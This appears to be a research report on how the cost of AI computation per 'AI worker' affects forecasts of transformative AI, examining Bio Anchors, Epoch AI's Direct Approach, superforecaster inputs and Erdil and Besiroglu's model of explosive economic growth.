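The cost of a fixed level of AI ability is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

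Chip performance per dollar rises only about 1.5-fold a year, so unless sellers' margins have collapsed, most of the decline in price must come from AI needing less computation for the same result. If margins have stayed constant, compute per worker on these tests would be falling almost ninefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold overestimate of today's compute per worker would be only about a year out of date.

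The speed at which costs fall varies a good deal, however. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached but 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because the first company to reach it can charge a premium for a while. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for maths and 7- to 10-fold for games. *The Price of Progress* cites another study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.

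Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the list price of a token, adjusted for the model's ability, fell about 40% a year. At that rate a tenfold fall takes four and a half years, compared with 11 months at 13-fold a year. Zhu tracks prices across the whole range of models on sale, while Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score. A firm replacing labour would look for the cheapest model that can do the job, so a growth model should use a rate closer to 13-fold a year.

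But firms pay for completed tasks, and cheaper tokens do not make a task cheaper if the model needs enough extra tokens to offset the savings. Zhu's data do not show that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task has fallen. This is only weak evidence that the price has stopped falling, because the token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026 and cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier.

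Longer reasoning raises compute per worker. A model that writes ten times as many tokens before it answers needs roughly ten times the computation. If GPT-5's successors could do harder jobs only by thinking that much longer, OpenAI's 7 million AI workers would fall to 700,000. Using a stronger model also raises compute per worker. Li and Bye estimate that the same chips provide 11 to 57 times as many working hours with DeepSeek V4 Pro as with the best models.

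This makes it risky to apply the benchmark trend to a whole economy. The 13-fold decline describes work that AI can already do. A job that AI first manages in 2028, using the largest model and a lot of reasoning, starts out expensive and gets cheaper only later. Average compute per worker could therefore stay flat or rise while the cost of every task falls. Zhu's list prices show a similar pattern. The average price of the models on sale rose about 7% a year, and all of the quality-adjusted decline came from newer models being more capable.

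Hardware design also affects how many AI workers existing chips could run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) addresses Carlsmith's warning by comparing chips on memory and the connections between chips as well as on FLOP/s. By this measure, the capacity to run agents has grown so much faster than computing power that the FLOP/s per agent fell by about 43% in a year, without any improvement in the AI itself.

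### Tokens and finished work

Neither tokens nor brain operations measure completed work. A model uses tokens whether or not its attempt succeeds, and Carlsmith's figure presupposes software that may be very hard to create. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported trying six models, including the top two on its own capabilities index, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it sets for employees. If no model can do a job at a research institute, millions of AI workers counted this way may produce a lot of text but very little useful work.

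METR's tasks partly answer this because they link tokens to finished work that took a person a known amount of time. The resulting headcount of 2.4 to 24 million is lower than the 80 million estimated from thinking speed, but still large. The mismatch can also favor the AI. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need in thought.

Failed attempts have a fairly small effect if they are obvious. An AI worker that succeeds half the time takes twice as much computing per finished task, a difference of less than a third of an order of magnitude. Hidden failures are more serious because somebody has to check the work. If checking an hour's worth of AI output takes a person six minutes, each checker can keep up with at most ten AI workers, and cheaper computing doesn't raise that limit until AI can do the checking too.

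The reply covers only tasks AI can complete. Epoch AI makes the same restriction when it says that people can do many tasks that AI can't, however much computing power it uses. For those tasks there is no compute per worker to estimate, and more chips would not supply the missing labour. The staff tests measure how far AI still is from meeting the training requirement, and a forecast of automation needs a separate estimate of that gap.

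## Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach: forecasts built on a hardware trend

Two forecasts from the early 2020s quantify that gap. Each estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and the year when a developer could afford it. Ajeya Cotra wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), or Bio Anchors for short, at Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's Direct Approach followed in 2023. Both assume that chips keep getting cheaper for decades, though other inputs turned out to affect the forecast dates more.

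### Six guesses based on biology

Cotra took the human brain as proof that a finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. Nobody knows what should count as the brain's "training", so she combined six answers. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's summary and assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
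| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback in seconds to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As short horizon, with feedback in 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As short horizon, with feedback in 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

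The last 10% of the probability covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped, and Cotra considered it her largest source of uncertainty. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Davidson's model and *GATE* both reuse this distribution.

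These numbers implicitly depend on compute per worker. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's FLOP/s by 32 years, so a tenfold higher figure for the brain raises the requirement tenfold. In the three horizon anchors, a higher figure also means a bigger network, which needs more data. If data needs grow in proportion to the network's size, the same tenfold increase raises the requirement a hundredfold.

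### What a developer could afford

Cotra estimated the effective compute of the largest affordable training run by multiplying spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until about 2040. It then stays at 1% of the largest economy's output, which grows 3% a year. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, up to a limit that varies by anchor. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.

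Bio Anchors compared the compute that would be affordable each year with the training requirement, and estimated an 8% chance that the required compute would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra gave 2050 as her median and moved it to 2040 in a 2022 update.

A date near 2050 is also sensitive to the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s and to hardware prices. The figures in this paragraph are this report's own calculations and ignore the limits on algorithms and prices. With spending at its cap, effective compute grows 71% to 92% a year, so a tenfold increase takes about four years. A tenfold error in the brain's FLOP/s would therefore move the date by about four years under the lifetime anchor and by up to about eight under the horizon anchors. If prices halved every 1.7 years from 2025, as they have recently, the date would come four to five years sooner, while halving every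 4.1 years would delay it by five to six years.

If compute prices halve every 2.5 years, a fall of six OOMs takes 50 years, so prices reach Cotra's limit around 2075 and the limit hardly affects the median. But six OOMs may be optimistic. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips can improve by about two OOMs within the current technology, and by six if they approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. These are gains per joule and Cotra's are per dollar, so the two six-OOM limits need not match. But if prices could fall by only two OOMs from their 2025 level, Cotra's hardware trend would end in the early 2040s, before her original median.

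### Fooling a judge for the length of a paper

The Direct Approach replaces the brain with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error from its size and its training data. Epoch AI used the law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the model's error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the error that no model can avoid, because human writing is partly unpredictable. As L approaches E, the model's text becomes harder to tell from a person's.

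Epoch AI reasoned that an AI is good enough to do the science if experts can't tell its scientific writing from a scientist's. An internal poll put how much text experts must be able to read without telling the difference at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The staff also guessed that human judges need about 53 times as much text as a perfect judge. With middle values for both estimates, the AI has to fool a perfect judge for only about 400 tokens, or 300 words (calculated here).

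Both guesses matter a great deal because error falls slowly with compute. If developers split compute optimally between model size and data, making text ten times harder to detect takes about 6.5 OOMs more training compute, according to this report's calculation from the exponents above. Epoch AI considers imitation a harder test than AI needs to pass, so it cuts the number of OOMs needed beyond 10²⁵ FLOP by two sevenths. That still leaves more than 4.5 OOMs.

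The published tests show how changing the inputs affects the forecast dates. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* changed the inputs of a version with a median of 2033. It tested the scaling law in a separate notebook with different assumptions, so only the size of the resulting shift in the date is informative.

| Change to the Direct Approach | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
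| Judges' slowness: range cut from 6.6–433 to 5–100 | 2033 | 2039 |
| Judges' slowness: range cut to 2–5 | 2033 | 2076 |
| Threshold ten times longer | 2033 | 2057 |
| Epoch AI's corrected version of DeepMind's scaling law | 2054 | 2044 |

Changes in the opposite direction brought the date forward much less. Epoch AI had already ruled out requirements of 10²⁵ FLOP or less, since a training run of about that size had had no transformative effect. The corrected scaling law lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP. The forecast can't be precise, because revising a guess about human judges moves it by decades. Epoch AI presents it as an illustration of where trends lead.

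The hardware part starts from a projection for the fastest graphics chips. Epoch AI adds gains from specialising chips for AI, with a median of about 26% a year and a cap of 250-fold, which takes 24 years to reach at that pace. (The published equation takes the larger of the two quantities where a cap needs the smaller, presumably a slip.)

Longer chip lifetimes also partly offset slower progress in this model, because buyers keep chips longer when the replacements are little better. A chip lasts three years when chips improve 30% a year, and twelve years when they don't improve at all. Over twelve years it does four times as much work per dollar of purchase price, so a complete halt in chip design would initially offset 0.6 OOMs of the lost progress.

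### Other people's inputs

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and 89 experts. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model without changing its training requirement.

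| Bio Anchors | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (2022 update) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on it doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Algorithms halve compute needs every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
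| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

The median moved by 40 years, and Hadshar found that growth in spending was the largest single cause, with the price of compute another major one. Using the optimistic end of the superforecasters' range for every input gave a date of about 2065, and using the pessimistic end gave a date after 2100.

A rough calculation for this report is consistent with this. Over 25 years, the slower price trend reduces compute by 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs), the slower growth in spending by 2.1, and the smaller starting budget by 1.5. Faster algorithms offset some of this until they reach their limit. After that, cheaper compute and higher spending together add only 29% a year, so each missing OOM takes nine years to make up. A hardware disagreement that adds five or six years by itself can therefore contribute to a much longer delay.

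However, the superforecasters and Cotra answered slightly different questions. The superforecasters forecast the retail price of computation on widely used processors, while Cotra counted improvements specific to machine learning and allowed for new technologies such as optical computing.

In a companion exercise, Hadshar put tournament forecasts into the Direct Approach, whose median at the time was 2036. No tournament question matched the model's hardware inputs, so Hadshar left them unchanged.

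| Direct Approach | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (OOMs a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

So the date moved by 16 to 29 years with the hardware trend unchanged. Growth in spending again mattered most, closely followed by algorithms, and the starting cost hardly mattered.

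The forecasters' own estimates were far lower than those either model produces from their inputs. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that by 2070 world output would rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. With the superforecasters' inputs, Bio Anchors gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by that date, and the Direct Approach gives 53%. Hadshar thinks the superforecasters would probably have rejected the models' assumptions.

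The forecasters' cautious spending estimate of $35 million for 2024 was already too low when the tournament closed, if Epoch AI is right that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in August 2022.

### What chips have done since

Epoch AI has measured a 49% yearly improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar since 2023, which is a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Cotra's 2.5 years is slightly above that interval and the superforecasters' 4.1 years is well above it. The measurements cover only three years, but the rate is about the same over nine. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, or a doubling every 1.7 years (calculated here).

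The measured rate of progress depends on the number format. A chip often performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. To compare chips fairly, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may therefore get twice the FLOP per dollar while this adjusted measure stays flat. That one-time gain equals 1.7 years of progress at the trend rate, and it would look like faster progress in a series that counted plain FLOP and mixed formats. Cotra's projections included a factor of about two from this change.

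Cotra's starting level for FLOP per dollar needed more correction than her trend did. In 2022 she noted that a newer chip was two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, that large buyers paid two to three times less, and that developers now kept chips busy half the time instead of a third. Together, these multiply FLOP per dollar by 6 to 13.5. A tenfold correction equals eight years of progress at her assumed pace.

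The revised level holds up well. In late 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. Running 16-bit arithmetic at half speed for three years, that hardware would perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This is close to her figure of 3.8 × 10¹⁸, though the calculation leaves out the cost of electricity and buildings.

Meanwhile the total amount of computing power has grown much faster than its price has fallen.

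| Quantity, as measured by Epoch AI | Growth a year | Doubling time | Years per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5× | 20 months | 5.8 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 2.5 |
| Total computing capacity, latest year | 2.6× | 9 months | 2.4 |
| Total computing capacity, 2022 to early 2026 | 3.3× | 7 months | 1.9 |
| Capacity to run agents, latest year | 4.6× | 5 months | 1.5 |

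Higher spending explains most of the difference. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, buyers spent $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Spending rose 16-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold rose 40-fold. Spending accounts for three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale (calculated here). The pattern continued in 2026, when Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the TPU chips it makes for Google in the third quarter than in the second, and the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

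Installed compute is also a running total, so it grows even when annual purchases don't. With purchases growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up 60% of all the compute ever bought. A slowdown in sales therefore quickly slows growth in the total, which has already fallen from 3.3-fold a year to 2.6-fold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown in sales, though they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Capacity to run agents has grown faster than either sales or installed compute, helped by faster memory.

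A forecaster who assumed that the AI workforce also doubles every 1.7 years would expect a tenfold increase to take almost six years. At the latest growth rate for agents, it takes eighteen months, as long as buyers keep increasing their spending.

### How the forecasts look in 2026

Cotra's median now looks too late, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress, an input she had barely researched. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, draws on John Crox's report card on Davidson's successor model. By its account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts for spending and price-performance were fairly close, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was 200%.

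The error about algorithms accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale, and is seven times as large as the difference between a 2.5-year and a 1.7-year hardware doubling time (both comparisons are this report's calculations). Cotra had relied mostly on a single study of image recognition and rounded its rate down, arguing that progress would be slower on a broad task than on a narrow one. She had thought her hardware prices "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates.

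Davidson's model gave a date of about 2030 when Crox entered updated growth rates. Bio Anchors had given only an 8% chance that the compute would be affordable that early. Astral Codex Ten cites a criticism by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn that explains some of this overconfidence. Cotra entered the price trend and algorithmic progress as single values, so her spread of dates didn't include her uncertainty about either.

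The choice of anchor has mattered less than critics expected. Models mastered tasks that take people seconds long ago, without causing an industrial revolution, which counts against the shortest horizons. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the model's dates, because the extreme anchors on either side cancel out. The choice still matters for anyone who thinks the truth is near one end of the distribution. Moving from the short-horizon to the medium-horizon anchor adds 2.5 orders of magnitude to the compute required, which takes four and a half years at the growth rate Cotra expected and under two and a half at the actual rate.

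The Direct Approach has fared better so far. After several revisions, including higher growth rates for spending and algorithms, Epoch AI's version has a median of 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and 57% by 2030. Removing the 10% that did not come true moves the median only to 2030 (calculated here).

Its benchmark, scientific writing, has also proved worth watching. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial part of the research. Mathematics is one of the fields where AI is strongest, and this level of use is still far from automating science, but it is much closer than a median date of 2050 would have suggested.

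Neither forecast goes beyond the date. How fast output then grows depends on what each AI worker costs, which neither model calculates.

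## Erdil and Besiroglu's model of labour that can be bought

Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 model assumes that AI can already replace a person in any job, which is the point where Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach end. It gives the growth rate of an economy that spends part of its output on such AI, so an error in compute per worker changes how fast the economy grows, not only when fast growth begins.

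### Output buys workers

Output follows the production function introduced earlier, Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α). Two more equations describe how investment adds to the workforce and to the capital stock each year:

dL/dt = s × f × Y / c̄ − δ_L × L

dK/dt = s × (1 − f) × Y − δ_K × K

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Y | Output per year | $20 trillion (US, 2019) |
| L | Workers, human and AI | 180 million at the start |
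| K | Capital, such as machines and buildings | $70 trillion at the start |
| A | Level of technology | Constant, set to reproduce US output |
| α | Exponent on labour | 0.7 |
| s | Share of output saved and invested | 0.2 in the main example |
| f | Share of investment spent on AI workers | Chosen to maximise growth |
| c̄ ("c-bar") | Average cost of one AI worker | About $15,000 |
| δ_L, δ_K | Shares of AI workers and capital that wear out each year | Small enough to ignore |

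The cost c̄ is the purchase price of an AI worker, not a wage. The worker keeps working until its hardware wears out. Technology and hardware prices stay fixed in this version of the model, so all growth comes from buying more workers and capital.

### Why the cost of a worker sets the growth rate

In the long run L and K grow at the same rate, g. Leaving out wear, the workforce grows at s × f × Y / (c̄ × L) and capital at s × (1 − f) × Y / K. Setting the two equal gives the long-run amount of capital per worker:

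K/L = c̄ × (1 − f) / f

Putting this ratio back into the production function gives

g = s × A × f^α × (1 − f)^(1−α) × c̄^(−α)

Growth is highest when f equals α, which means spending 70% of investment on AI workers. With the American values, g is about 1,262 × s × c̄^(−0.7).

Growth before depreciation is proportional to c̄^(−0.7), where c̄ is the cost per worker, so a tenfold higher cost cuts growth to 20% of its former value. The economy adapts by giving each expensive worker more capital, which keeps growth from falling to a tenth. Many economists use α for capital's share of output, in which case the exponent is −(1−α). With a capital share of 0.35, a tenfold higher cost leaves growth at 22% of its former value. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reach the same exponent in a model where owners can turn capital into either ordinary equipment or robots.

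Saving enters differently. Doubling the saving rate doubles growth, which makes up for a 2.7-fold increase in cost.

Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive when g is at least 0.3. The condition for this is

c̄ ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

An economy that saves 10% of its output can pay at most $5,600 per AI worker. At 20% saving the threshold is $15,000, and at 40% it is about $40,000. (A continuous rate of 0.3 compounds to 35% a year. Using 30% in ordinary terms would raise each threshold by about a fifth.)

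The costs and growth rates in the rest of this section are new calculations from these equations, unless a source is named. The growth rates are continuous and assume a 20% saving rate.

### What an AI worker costs

To estimate c̄, Erdil and Besiroglu start with Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year. They divide this by the 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a year that each dollar of hardware provides and get $15,000. This is exactly the threshold for explosive growth at 20% saving, so their central case only just qualifies.

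| Compute per worker | Cost per AI worker | Long-run growth | Saving rate needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | $1,500 | 151% | 4% |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | $15,000 | 30% | 20% |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | $150,000 | 6% | 100% |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | $1.5 million | 1.2% | Impossible |

If each worker required 10¹⁶ FLOP/s of compute, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at 2023 prices. They call 10¹⁶ FLOP/s a higher-end estimate, though Carlsmith's preferred method gives estimates as high as 10¹⁷.

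The hardware figure also depends on assumptions unrelated to the brain. It assumes that an H100 costs $30,000, performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and runs at 40% of that speed. A footnote adds a $30,000 energy bill over three years, but the 2 × 10¹⁸ figure follows only if that bill is left out. Including it would raise c̄ to about $38,000. Leaving out energy introduces little error, because an H100 draws about 700 watts, so three years of electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour costs less than $2,000.

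The assumed chip speed matters more. At *GATE*'s figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the chip's speed on 16-bit numbers, an AI worker costs $75,000 and long-run growth is 10%. The paper also counts a brain's worth of computation running day and night as one worker. Adjusting for working hours by counting it as 4.2 full-time employees would instead cut the cost to $3,600 and raise growth to 82%.

Chips have become cheaper since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $26,000 in 2025 and finds that Nvidia's newer GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar. The table applies these prices to a worker that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

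| Hardware | Cost per worker, 8-bit rating | Growth | Cost per worker, 16-bit rating | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at its 2023 price | $19,000 | 26% | $75,000 | 10% |
| H100 at its 2025 price | $16,000 | 28% | $65,000 | 11% |
| Nvidia GB300 | $7,000 | 51% | $28,000 | 20% |
| Google TPU v6e | $2,800 | 98% | $11,000 | 37% |

The last two rows are approximate because Epoch AI's performance measure mixes number formats. The TPU price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and an outside buyer would probably pay more.

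Chips also need servers, which add to the cost. The bank Morgan Stanley estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, will cost $55,000 and that a rack of 72 will cost $7.8 million, about twice as much as the chips alone. If the same ratio holds for the GB300, growth falls from 51% to 32% on the 8-bit rating and from 20% to 12% on the 16-bit one. With Nvidia's current hardware and a brain-sized compute requirement, the model's result is still close to the threshold or well short of it.

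All of these figures include the cost of computation but not of robots for physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu note that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000, though prices could fall considerably as production grows. If every AI worker needed a $100,000 robot as well as $15,000 of chips, growth would be 7%. Chips would then be a small part of the cost of each worker, so a tenfold error in compute per worker would matter much less. Ten times the computation would lower growth to 4%, and a tenth of it would raise growth only to 8%.

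### The years before the long run

The formula describes an economy that has already adjusted to cheap labour. At the start, the United States has $389,000 of capital per worker, while the long-run ratio is $6,400 if an AI worker costs $15,000. Until the workforce grows enough to bring capital per worker down to that level, AI workers are by far the better investment.

Investing a fifth of American output, $4 trillion, in AI workers at about $15,000 each would buy 267 million of them in the first year. Output would at first grow 104% a year. After five and a half years it would be 18 times as high, and growth would have slowed to 30%. At $150,000 per worker, growth would start at 10% and take 16 years to slow to 6%. In this first phase, a tenfold higher cost cuts growth to a tenth, a stronger effect than in the long run.

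AI workers can be worth buying even at prices far too high for explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek show that owners start building robots once capital per worker passes a level proportional to a robot's cost. With the American figures, robots are worth building at any price below about $900,000, or below about $210,000 if chips last three years and other capital loses 5% of its value a year. Between that price and the threshold for explosive growth, firms would replace people with machines while the economy grew at a fairly ordinary pace. Rising wages raise the break-even price over time, so even expensive robots eventually become profitable.

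Depreciation matters more than the paper suggests. If chips last three years and other capital loses 5% a year, growth at $15,000 per worker is about 9%, not 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that even if 30% of all capital wore out each year, a saving rate of 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached, would restore explosive growth. Chips should also last longer if their designs never improve. The Direct Approach assumes they would then last twelve years, which would give growth of 23%.

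With depreciation, a high cost per worker can stop growth as well as slow it. If chips last three years and the saving rate is 20%, the economy cannot keep growing when AI workers cost more than about $29,000 each, because they wear out faster than savings can replace them. Depreciation also lowers the threshold for explosive growth from $15,000 to about $6,700 per worker.

Delays between saving and finished factories, by contrast, make growth less sensitive to compute per worker. Erdil and Besiroglu model these delays by having investment catch up gradually with saving. In one example, where the rate of catching up equals the growth rate without delays, growth falls to about 62% of what it would have been. They consider this effect smaller than the uncertainty about saving and productivity, but an average delay of three years still lowers growth in their central case from 30% to 19%, which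 is below the threshold. The loss is largest when AI is cheap. At $1,500 per worker, growth falls from 151% to 56%, but at $150,000 it only falls from 6% to 5%.

### What falling chip prices add

If hardware gets cheaper every year, c̄ falls and growth speeds up. If we ignore wear, the formula still gives the growth rate of output, using the current value of c̄ instead of a fixed one. The growth rate rises at 0.7 times the rate at which c̄ falls.

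Erdil and Besiroglu cite hardware costs that halve every 2.5 years, which doubles the growth rate in their model every 3.6 years. At the 49% yearly improvement that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the growth rate doubles every 2.5 years. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this kind of accelerating growth with robots that double in number in the first year and triple in the second.

The hardware trend also makes up for a high starting cost. At $150,000 per worker, growth begins at 6% and reaches 30% once costs have fallen tenfold. This takes 3.3 doubling times, as in the minimal model, or 8.3 years at the older trend and 5.8 years at the recent one. If AI able to do every job is still 10 to 20 years away, Erdil and Besiroglu expect hardware to be 10 to 100 times cheaper by then. Better software could lower c̄ by another factor of 10 to 100.

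Over longer periods the trend matters more than the starting cost. Ten years of growth at 30% multiplies output by 20. If hardware costs halve every 2.5 years over the same decade, the formula multiplies output by about 10,000, which suggests that something outside the model would limit growth first.

### When AI also produces ideas

So far technology has stood still, so doubling labour and capital has only doubled output, which economists call constant returns to scale. AI workers that also do research raise A, and returns then increase. Erdil and Besiroglu describe research with the equation

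(1/A) × dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is spending on research and ∝ means "is proportional to". A larger φ means that new ideas get harder to find faster as technology advances. A λ below one means that doubling research spending less than doubles progress. The ratio r = λ/φ measures the overall return to research. Growth accelerates without limit whenever

r + d > 1

where d is the returns to scale on everything that investment can expand. If doubling all those inputs doubles output, d is 1. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated r at about 0.32 for the US economy, so d only has to exceed 0.68.

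Compute per worker does not appear in this condition. Growth eventually becomes explosive however expensive AI workers are, as long as someone keeps buying them, but their cost determines how long that takes. With r at 0.32 and λ at 1, the growth rate is roughly proportional to output to the power 0.24, so a tenfold increase in output raises the growth rate by about three quarters. Output would have to rise nearly 800-fold for general research alone to offset a tenfold higher c̄. Falling chip prices offset the same increase in under a decade.

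Research on chips and software has had much higher returns than the economy-wide average. Trammell and Korinek put r at about 5 for semiconductors, if that industry has borrowed little from others, and above 1 for software. Both kinds of research lower c̄ directly. In the model, the hardware trend then speeds up as the AI workforce grows, instead of staying fixed.

How soon such research gets going also depends on compute per worker. Trammell and Korinek estimate that at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker, Nvidia's chips could support about 10 million virtual researchers in early 2026, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, they could support only a million, a tenth of the human total. The chip stock has been doubling about every ten months, so the higher compute requirement would delay parity with human researchers by a little under three years.

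*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these channels. Better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where output heads towards infinity.

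### Objections to the inputs

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine arguments against explosive growth and rate how likely each is to block it. "Unlikely" means a 10% to 33% chance, and "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%.

Chip supply gets the least attention, even though it affects c̄ most directly. The paper concedes that its cost estimate ignores how rising demand for computing power would affect prices, and gives no separate probability for this. In the model, initial investment in AI workers is $4 trillion a year for the United States alone, about 17 times the annual rate of worldwide spending on AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, *Explosive Growth from AI*, acknowledges that demand could push prices up but considers large price falls from better technology very likely. If demand doubled the price of chips and servers, long-run growth would fall by 38%.

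Land and energy are the main physical bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that humanity could use about 1,000 times as much energy as it does now before using all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and could build on about 100 times as much land. With no gains in efficiency, an economy growing 30% a year would run out of land in under 18 years, after output had risen a hundredfold. They are more concerned by how often new bottlenecks have appeared in the past, from which they calculate a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They still think this objection is unlikely to hold, partly because buying AI workers could produce a burst of explosive growth before any bottleneck took effect.

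Adding a scarce resource does change the central result. Trammell and Korinek include land and natural resources, which account for less than 5% of income, as an input that investment cannot expand. Long-run growth then equals the rate of technological progress divided by the resource share. With a 5% share, technology that improves 1% a year supports growth of 20% a year. The cost of a robot does not appear in this formula, so c̄ affects the level of output and the path to the long run but no longer the final growth rate. The old formula stays fairly accurate for a long time, because increasing labour and capital a hundredfold lowers growth by only about a fifth.

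On how quickly an economy can add factories and other capital, Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached 15%. Explosive growth would need to be about twice that peak, though AI would be available to help build. But China was copying methods that richer countries had already developed, so its record is weaker evidence for an economy that has to invent its own.

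Another objection is that people may not want everything the AI workers could produce. Doubling the human population may double output without making anyone richer, since there are twice as many consumers. If AI workers don't consume, their output has to go to the same number of people, who may not want twice as much of everything. Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection has some merit, especially if AI can't speed up research. They reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology.

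Regulation could raise c̄ by making AI more expensive to train or run. It could also require people to do some of the work, which would bring back the ceiling on output. Erdil and Besiroglu think governments could enforce limits on training runs above about 10²⁷ FLOP for some time, since such runs need so much hardware. They expect enforcement to get harder as training gets cheaper, and governments to be tempted to defect by the potential gains. They compare this to nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons but didn't stop it. They also cite Britain's attempts from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its textile machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country, which smugglers defeated. They think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, but the historical evidence is limited because no government has had to decide whether to permit a technology this valuable.

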